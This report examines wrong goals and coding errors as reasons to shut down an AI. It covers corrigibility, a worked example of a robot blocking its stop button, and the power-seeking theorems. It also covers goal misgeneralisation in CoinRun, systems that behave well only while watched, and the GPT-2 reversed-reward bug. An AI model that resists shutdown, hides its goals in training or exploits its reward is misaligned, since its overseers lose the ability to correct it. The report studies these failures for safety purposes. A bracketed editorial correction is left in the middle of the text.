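# Wrong goals and coding errors as reasons to stop an AI

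## Two reasons to stop an AI, and what a shutdown mechanism has to do

A shutdown mechanism is any means people use to stop an AI system. It can be a routine inside the system that halts it on command, or an external switch on the power supply. People may want one because the system pursues a goal that does not match what they value, or because a mistake in its code makes it compute something its designers did not intend. The two problems can look the same to someone watching the system misbehave. They differ in where the fault lies and who could have found it, and a mechanism that works for one may fail for the other.

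Most of the theory is about *agents*, which are systems that choose their actions to achieve a goal.

### One robot and three faults

A warehouse robot carries parcels to a loading dock. Its designers write a scoring rule that gives one point for every parcel that reaches the dock and subtracts five for every parcel the robot drops. A training process then runs the robot through thousands of simulated shifts and adjusts it to earn more points.

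Suppose the rule has no term for the people who walk the aisles. The robot learns to take corners at full speed, and staff jump out of its way. The fault is in the rule, which the program carried out correctly.

Now suppose the designers did think of the staff and got the rule right. In every simulated shift, the dock was behind a red door, so the robot learned to carry parcels to red doors. In its new building, a red door leads to the canteen. The robot steers and grips as well as ever, but it stacks the day's parcels among the lunch tables.

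Even if the rule is right on paper and the robot encounters nothing unexpected, a programmer may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The robot then earns five points for each parcel it drops, so it picks parcels up and drops them all day.

The points are the robot's *reward*, the number that a training process or an environment gives an agent for its actions. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that designers may program this function in advance or the system may learn it. A learned utility function can differ from the reward. The canteen robot was rewarded for deliveries to the dock but learned a utility function about red doors. Whether a robot "tries" or "wants" anything in the human sense matters little here. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, requires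 only that agents act as if they do.

The speeding robot is a case of *misspecification*, in which the code correctly implements the written goal or reward, but that goal or reward is not what the designers want. The canteen robot is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward was right in training, but the system learned a different goal that shows only in new situations. Both are forms of *value mismatch*, which is any gap between the goal an AI pursues and what people value. The parcel-dropping robot has a *coding error*, meaning that the program does not do what its designers wrote down or meant it to compute. It also ends up with a bad goal, but anyone could find out why by comparing the code with the designers' document.

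Writers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" differently, some more broadly than others. The strict sense comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which requires that the feedback in training was correct, that the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. If the robot jams itself against a wall because someone mounted its camera upside down, it has lost a capability, so the case does not count. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to include reward tampering, where a system seizes control of the mechanism that gives it reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. A slightly looser definition would cover any value mismatch. From here on, this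 report uses the strict sense, because a looser one would obscure whether the designers' rule was at fault.

### Why a wrong goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the robot understands what the supervisor's stop button does. It assigns 400 points to a full shift and 200 to a shift that the button ends at noon. If it carries on as usual, it estimates a 0.5 probability that the supervisor will press the button. If it first parks a pallet in front of the button, that probability falls to 0.1, but it loses 10 points to the detour whether or not the button is pressed. Carrying on is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 300 expected points, and blocking the button is worth 0.1 × 190 + 0.9 × 390 = 370, so a robot that maximises expected points blocks the button.

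In general, write V for the value of running on and v for the value of an early stop, both by the agent's own utility function. Let p be the probability of a stop if the agent leaves the button alone, q the lower probability if it interferes, and c the cost of interfering. Interference pays whenever

(p − q)(V − v) > c.

The argument holds for all three faults because it doesn't depend on what the robot counts. V and v may measure fast deliveries past frightened staff, parcels behind red doors, or parcels on the floor.

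Even if the robot knows about the fault, that does not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises some utility U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U*. By default it has a reason to stop them from making the change, because the change scores badly by U, the only standard it applies. Similarly, telling the parcel-dropping robot about the typo would leave V and v where they were.

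The argument depends on two conditions, though. First, the goal must take time to pursue. If the programmer's error had turned the point for each delivery into a penalty and left the drop penalty alone, the robot would do best by moving nothing, V would equal v, and the robot would lose nothing by being stopped. Utility indifference, a design that compensates the agent for being shut down, is meant to make V and v equal. Second, the agent must know about the stop and be able to affect it. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not know about the stop and cannot affect it, so, as Thornley observes, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A plain switch is enough for a system like that, whatever is wrong with its goal.

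Philosophers have raised several objections to the argument that an AI will avoid shutdown. The argument is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a wide range of goals share certain means, including survival. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests this thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will choose what promotes its survival, though he does find a bias towards keeping its desires as they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the case for shutdown avoidance does not depend on a bias in randomly chosen desires, because an early shutdown by definition sets back any goal that requires the AI to keep running for some time.

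The reply seems right for the faults at issue here, because developers train systems for jobs that last a shift or a month rather than drawing goals at random.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "For the faults at issue here the reply seems the stronger of the two: developers do not draw goals at random, they train systems for jobs that last a shift or a month."]

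One of Gallow's points still holds after the reply: something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, because pursuing it has drawbacks and may fail. In the inequality, V must therefore exceed v by enough to outweigh c.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying in operation can serve one goal while damaging the whole set. He also doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic cases from experiments in which language models evaded a shutdown script. The point about many goals is a good one. A robot that gives real weight to what the staff ask of it has a further reason not to block their button, and that reason may be decisive. But when a supervisor reaches for the button, one of the things in doubt is whether the robot gives their requests that weight. The designers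 may have left it out of the rule, training may have failed to instil it, or a programmer may have reversed its sign.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which contradicts Soares and colleagues on U and U* (and Gallow on desires). If they are right, the robot may have no reason to resist retraining, but it would still lose the afternoon's points if it were switched off at noon.

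### What people ask of the agent

Soares and colleagues observe that as AI systems grow more capable, their goals grow more complex, and programmers become less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try. This is tolerable with present systems, because people who discover a bug can stop the system and change whatever they like. A system that matched or surpassed human general intelligence might be able to interfere. They move between badly specified goals and bugs without separating the two as reasons to stop an AI.

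They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and they set at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

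These conditions require much more than we ask of an ordinary machine with an off switch. A robot that halts on command but doesn't report a loose wire in its shutdown button breaks the third condition, and one that commissions a second robot without a button breaks the fourth.

The *shutdown problem* is a smaller part of this, which Soares and colleagues chose as a model of the whole. Thornley defines it as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. His version does not cover repairing the button, changes to the agent's architecture, or other agents it creates. Without the competence requirement the problem would be trivial, since a robot with a flat battery meets the other two. Competence also matters commercially, because if the only agents that accept shutdown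 are useless, developers may build useful ones that do not.

Soares and colleagues ban *causing* a press because an agent that scores more by being shut down than by working might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press the button. Thorstad drops the ban from his own version because he does not assume that an agent does wrong in encouraging a stop when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A robot that reports its own fault and asks for a halt would be welcome, but a rule that rewards it for being halted also rewards it for running into the shelves to bring about a halt.

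### Four questions about a fault

Whether a fault requires a corrigible agent or only a reliable switch depends on where the error is, who can see it, whether the agent's own reasoning still gives it a reason to accept being stopped, and whether the same error could disable the shutdown mechanism.

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes its behaviour. The speeding robot has a gap between the first and second, and the canteen robot has one between the second and third. A reversed sign changes the second objective, so it falls in the same category as misspecification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise names only two sources of misalignment. This grouping is reasonable for studying what training does with the reward, because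 training responds to a typo exactly as it responds to a bad idea. It is less helpful to someone who has to find the fault, because a bad idea is visible in the design document, while a typo appears only in the code.

Even the two standard categories, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, can be hard to tell apart, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). In reward hacking, a system exploits a flawed reward. Shah and colleagues describe how InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative whatever the topic because its fine-tuning included few harmful questions. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice.

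Errors also differ in who can see them. Staff notice the speeding robot on its first day, but a programmer who checks its code against the rule finds nothing wrong. The canteen robot's error never showed in training. In an extreme case described by Shah and colleagues, a model with an undesired goal behaves exactly as intended throughout training because it knows that bad behaviour may get it shut down. A careful colleague could find the reversed sign in an afternoon, but the robot may have no way to find it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) treats programmer error as a separate reason to stop an AI, and models an AI that does not know its reward function may be wrong.

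That is relevant to whether the agent has a reason to accept a stop. A plain maximiser has no such reason in any of the three versions. Designers can try to supply one through *value learning*, in which the agent is unsure what people want and infers it from what they say and do. An order to stop is then evidence that the agent was about to do something bad. Carey accepts this as long as the order actually gives the agent that evidence, but argues that an error in the code that interprets the order can remove the agent's reason to stop.

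The last question is whether the error could disable the stop, which can happen in two ways. A wrong goal can give the agent a motive to interfere, as with the pallet, or the error can be in the stop mechanism itself. Suppose the designers enforce the button by deducting 1,000 points for every minute the robot keeps moving after a press, and the reversed sign is in the function that handles all penalties. The robot then earns 1,000 points for every minute it disobeys. A relay that cuts power to the wheels would avoid this error because it does not use that function.

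Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where all other assurances have failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that people have verified, rather than on a correct reward function and correct prior beliefs. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that has reason to resist its creators and merely lacks the means, because a system smarter than its designers may find means they did not think of.

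## The CoinRun agent: a correct reward and a wrong goal

The canteen robot is hypothetical, but researchers have built an agent with the same fault. It plays CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and the only coin is at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so new ones are easy to produce.

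*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else 0. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps, the agent could reliably reach the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and went to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

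The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level. The reward therefore could not reinforce one more than the other, and going right seems to be easier to learn.

### What the scores show

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues published their rates only as a graph, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and gave exact figures. Their trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the gap of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. That is plausible, since in one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Someone who looked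 only at the score would see an agent that gets the coin in most levels.

Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent and made the coin invisible in some of the tests. The average reward hardly changed.

"Go right" is a guess about what the agent learned. It might instead have learned to reach the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two components had learned different wrong goals, and anyone who inspected the critic to find the agent's goal would have got the wrong answer.

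In another environment, Keys and Chests, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue a means to the reward as if it were the goal. This matters for shutdown because staying switched on is a means to almost any reward.

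### A wrong goal or plain incompetence

An agent can also score badly because it lacks the skill to finish the level. As a rough test in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of skill if the agent died or got stuck, and to a wrong goal if it reached the end without the coin.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One explanation is that an *agent* produced it by aiming at some reward function R. The other is that a *device* did, meaning a fixed set of reactions d to whatever it observes. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the goals or devices under consideration:

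p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that each goal or device has in advance. The verdict is goal misgeneralisation if the test reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. They tried this on a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the place where the goal *used to be* came out as an agent's with probability 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored 0.0674. These were scripted paths, though, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

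The strict definition from Shah and colleagues also requires that the system can still do the intended task. They count a capability as present if a little tuning brings it out quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. One of their examples shows why this requirement matters. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training an expert bot often showed it the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost little reward. They also tried replacing the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it competently and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the bot even though it could see its past rewards, which were evidence that it was doing badly.

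This failure appeared in an agent that another team had built for other purposes. Shah and colleagues designed most of their other examples to fail, and they say that such examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

Their language model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model was to ask for their values before answering. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first.

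### How much variety prevents it

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing it randomly within the last fifth of each level was enough.

These results made the remedy look easy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the earlier team had not tried shares below 2%. They built three gridworlds of a similar kind and varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals require different behavior. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

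They also prove that ordinary training can fail in this way. Suppose the best possible score in any level is at most 1, and the two goals lead to different behavior in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, but stops within a margin ε of it. If α ≤ ε, the score of the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin. For example, if the coin is out of place in 1% of levels and the margin is 2%, the average score would not rule this agent out.

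Their alternative is to train against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin will then meet more and more levels with the coin in odd places. In theory, this rules out the wrong goal. The strongest version worked for every non-zero share they tried, but it relied on an algorithm that computed the best possible score for each level, and most real tasks have no such algorithm. When the adversary had to estimate the best score in Keys and Chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers have had the least chance to check it.

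Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the agent detect the ambiguity. Their algorithm used unrewarded test levels to produce two candidate rewards, then showed a person a typical image for each. After the person made that one choice, more training on the chosen reward raised the success rate to 71.70%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game, and the company was testing its own proprietary method.

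Two 2026 studies bear on whether anyone can predict the goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and most in two stages with different targets. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape affected the choices more than colour did, and agents trained in two stages still gave some value to features they had learned to value in the first.

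Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the details, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour over shape, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, created a more extreme case in small language models. They first trained a model on transcripts of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model played each about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the *same questions* labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0, because the reward had made the model choose Alice,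 who refuses questions labelled B.

They offer this as an existence proof and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. It convincingly shows that an agent's scores can rise under a correct reward while its performance collapses elsewhere.

### What this means for a shutdown order

Like MuZero, the CoinRun agent cannot affect its own shutdown, so a plain off switch is enough to stop it. The harder case is an agent with the same kind of fault that knows about the switch and can reach it.

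The error in such an agent is in the goal it learned, so a reviewer could read every line of the reward code and find it correct. Watching the agent in training would not reveal the error either, because the coin is always where the agent is going. To expose it, somebody has to move the coin, which means thinking of the relevant difference from training before the agent encounters it.

Developers can also train an agent to stop when told, but it may learn the wrong rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot reward it for halting when the supervisor presses a button, and in every simulated shift the supervisor presses it after the last parcel has gone. "Halt when the button is pressed" and "halt when the work is done" then earn the same reward. A robot that learned the second rule would pass every shutdown test, but it would keep working if someone pressed the button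 while parcels were still on the shelves.

That robot is merely mistaken about when to stop. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a worse case, in which a system behaves well in training only to avoid penalties. The paper predicts that such a system would seek power more directly once it detected that training was over. The experiments above do not test this prediction about future systems.

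### Why most compatible goals might disfavour shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to say how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. They start from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent has learned one function from this set.

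Suppose the agent is in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down permanently and the others lead to further states that are also new. Since the agent visited none of these states in training, its behaviour in training gives no evidence about their rewards. Shuffling those rewards among the new states therefore gives a function that is still in the set.

Some of the new states are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. Suppose the warehouse robot is in a new building, where it can shut down or keep returning to a charging bay. It collects the reward for shutdown once, but the reward for the bay at every visit. Each time step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ. Let V be the number of visits after discounting. If γ is close enough to 1, V is greater than 1.

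If a reward function gives 10 for shutdown and 2 for the bay, with V = 4, then shutting down is worth 10 and returning to the bay is worth 2 × 4 = 8, so the robot shuts down. With the two rewards swapped, shutting down is worth 2 and returning to the bay is worth 10 × 4 = 40, so the robot avoids shutdown.

If shutdown is the best choice, swapping the two rewards always makes staying on better, but the swap does not always do the reverse. Shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is larger than the bay's, and the swap moves that larger reward to the bay, where the robot collects it repeatedly. With 10 for the bay and 6 for shutdown, however, the robot stays on both before the swap (40 against 6) and after it (24 against 10).

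If there are n recurrent states like the bay, each function that favours shutdown corresponds to n different functions that disfavour it, one for each possible swap. A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the functions disfavour shutdown, which is at least nine in ten when there are nine recurrent states. Krakovna and Kramar convert this proportion into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any function in the set.

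They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a finite number of states and actions, a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it knows. The assumption about negative rewards matters because stopping early can be the better choice when each further step lowers the total reward. Brown and Young's mazes, for example, gave the agent a reward of -0.1 for every step that did not reach the goal.

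### The objection about the snake

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible functions are equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Although you have never been in this situation, the number of bad options hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away, because you can apply your experience with other people's property. If all compatible functions were equally likely, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about albino ones. Thorstad argues that current systems do better because they learn to represent things like theft and apply this knowledge to new cases. In the same way, an agent might work out that it should honour a shutdown request in a situation it has never seen.

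He is right about the assumption, and Brown and Young's results support him, since their agents' preferences among new objects followed from their training in a fairly regular way. So the nine-in-ten figure should not be read as a forecast. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that when theorems of this kind rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals, they give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

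A system can generalise regularly and still generalise wrongly. The CoinRun agent applied what it had learned to levels it had never seen, as Thorstad expects of a capable system, but it had learned to go right, which was the wrong goal. The snake example is reassuring because the reader already knows that ownership matters and colour doesn't. An agent that has only seen the button pressed at the end of a shift doesn't know which features matter for shutdown.

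The swap argument also still holds in a weaker form. Every function that favours shutdown still has its n partners. If the other assumptions hold, the agent is more likely to accept shutdown than to avoid it only if training makes the functions that favour shutdown, on average, more than n times as likely as their partners. Training may well do that, but only through examples of shutdown or related lessons that carry over, such as doing what people ask.

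Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that more of both would improve safety, but he denies that the theorem shows this. The gridworld results suggest that a few examples may not be enough. Developers would have to stage stops in the middle of tasks as well as at the end, including stops that the agent could prevent. Even then, an agent that can tell staged stops from real ones could learn to comply only with the staged ones, much as the model trained on questions labelled A learned to refuse the same questions labelled B.

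## GPT-2 and GPT-5: rewards that favoured the wrong thing and a reward with its sign reversed

The CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. When OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the reward itself was wrong. One task had a value mismatch, in which the people who judged the model's output preferred something the researchers did not want. On another task, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward.

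Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a model on tasks that only human judgement can define, such as writing a good summary. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which could already write fluent text because it had learned to predict text from the web. Paid labellers read an input and four outputs, and picked the best. The team used these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any output y for an input x a score r(x, y). The score is higher the more the output resembles what labellers pick. GPT-2 then wrote two million outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards the ones that scored well.

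### Labellers who preferred copies

For the summaries, the team used news articles and Reddit posts, and trained its main models on 60,000 comparisons. The team asked labellers to look for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to mark down information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit.

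The labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before this training and was accurate when it did, so the reward strengthened the habit. The researchers themselves checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. The source supported 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2. If this were the only explanation, it would be hard to call the copying a fault.

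But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers ranked copies above the human summaries, which the researchers read and found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. A script that just copies the first three sentences of the source beat the human summaries 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit, and it beat the trained model by a modest margin. OpenAI's other explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast and could check whether a summary was copied much more quickly than whether it was good, so they used copying as a shortcut, which the reward model then learned.

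This is misspecification, so a programmer could have read all of the code and found no mistake. The test scores didn't reveal the problem either, because labellers from the same company supplied them. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. Disagreement among the judges would have been a weak warning, since even two researchers who were trying to judge honestly chose the same output only about 60% of the time (random picks would agree 25% of the time).

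OpenAI also had to make changes outside the code. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which summarizes the company's next project on the same task, reports that it put much more effort into label quality and hired a few contractors directly.

### The term that keeps text close to natural language

GPT-2 did not train on r alone. A reward model is only reliable for the sort of text it has seen, and a model that maximises r without restraint can find strings that score very well and mean nothing. So the team subtracted a penalty:

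R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here ρ is the language model before reinforcement learning and π is the model in training. Each gives a probability to the output y after the input x. If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was before, the logarithm is about 2.3, and 2.3β is subtracted from the reward for that output. The average of this logarithm over everything π writes is the *KL divergence* between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term is usually called the KL penalty, and the constant β sets its strength.

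In the tasks where GPT-2 continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vivid style, the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Labellers judged only the style in these tasks, so r covered only part of what the team wanted.

The researchers also trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of the labellers. The model gave the same reply to unrelated passages, a string that began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave text like this a 99.97% probability of being positive.

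With the penalty in place, the best possible model has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

It multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that grows with the reward. Text that the original model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very large.

### What each reversed sign would do

R has two parts, so there are three ways to reverse signs in it. A small made-up example shows the difference. Let β = 1, and suppose there are only four things the model can write:

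- a plain sentence, with original probability 0.90 and r = 0;
- a cheerful sentence, with probability 0.09 and r = 4;
- a sexually explicit sentence, with probability 0.01 and r = −6;
- a string of gibberish, with probability 10⁻¹² and r = 0.

If all signs are correct, the cheerful sentence has a weight of 0.09 × e⁴ ≈ 4.9 and the plain one 0.90, so the model writes the cheerful sentence about 85% of the time. If only the sign of r is reversed, the explicit sentence has a weight of 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.0, the plain one still has 0.90, and the cheerful one has almost none. The model then writes the explicit sentence about 82% of the time. It remains as fluent as before, because the gibberish has a weight of only 10⁻¹².

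Reversing the penalty rewards the model for writing text that the original model found improbable. It also rewards concentrating π, so the best policy is to always write the one string with the highest r − β log ρ. By this measure, the cheerful sentence scores 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 and the gibberish scores 0 + 27.6 = 27.6. If r is reversed too, the explicit sentence scores 6 + 4.6 = 10.6, but the gibberish still scores highest, at 27.6.

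| Reversed | What the model maximises, on average | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − β log(π/ρ) | Cheerful, 85% of the time |
| r alone | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Explicit, 82% of the time |
| The penalty alone | r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish, always |
| Both | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish, always |

Only one of the three errors gives fluent text that people hate.

### The bug OpenAI described

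While OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully, somebody refactored the code, which means rewriting it without intending to change what it does, and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model was then rewarded for text that labellers would rate badly. OpenAI had told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished.

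The published explanation seems to conflict with the table if "the reward" means r. Ziegler and colleagues say that reversing the reward would normally have led to incoherent text, but that this bug also reversed the KL penalty. In the table, reversing r alone gives fluent text (second row), and reversing both r and the penalty gives gibberish (last row).

The description works if "the reward" means the total, R. Reversing the whole of R does give gibberish, as they say. Suppose the bug also reversed the penalty inside R before the code reversed the total. Then the model maximised

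−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ),

which is the second row. The penalty changed sign twice and came out right, while r changed sign once. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script by Jai and an author who signs as Writer, arrives at the same reconstruction. It suggests that a single deleted minus sign could have inverted a value that the code used both in the penalty and in the total. The script calls this only plausible, because OpenAI has never revealed the details. Where the minus sign was is indeed a guess, but the net effect hardly is, since any version in which the penalty ends up reversed predicts gibberish.

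OpenAI called the output "maximally bad", which is true by the standard of r but not necessarily by other standards. The reward model was trained to predict only what labellers liked and disliked in short passages of fiction, so the worst output by its measure was obscene fiction. The same typo would be more harmful with a more accurate model of what people value. The result also depended on the language model already being able to write. An agent trained from scratch on a reversed reward will often fail to learn anything useful, which is inconvenient but safe.

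The harmful version is also harder to spot on a graph. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that practitioners watch the KL divergence during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. That check would catch both kinds of gibberish. In the sentiment experiments, the program automatically raised β whenever the divergence exceeded a target of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so a reversed penalty would have pushed the model away more strongly as the divergence grew. If only r had been reversed, the same controller would have held the divergence near its target all night, and the graph would have looked normal.

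### GPT-5 and the goblins

Seven years later OpenAI had a much milder problem with models that had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI took months to find the cause, which it explains in *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026).

The habit became noticeable after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but at the time this didn't look alarming.

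Mentions of creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

Some of this came from the system prompt, the text that a developer places in front of every conversation. The prompt for the Nerdy style told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, and it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Nothing in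 OpenAI's account suggests a coding error, although The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* has "training bug" in its headline. Like the copied summaries, this was misspecification, because the reward was meant to favour playfulness but favoured a particular way of sounding playful.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins turned up without it. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples with the prompt and samples without. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could have made this worse:

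1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain creature words.
2. The model uses those words more often in the answers it generates during training.
3. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text.
4. The next round of training starts from a model that is more inclined to use the words.

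OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

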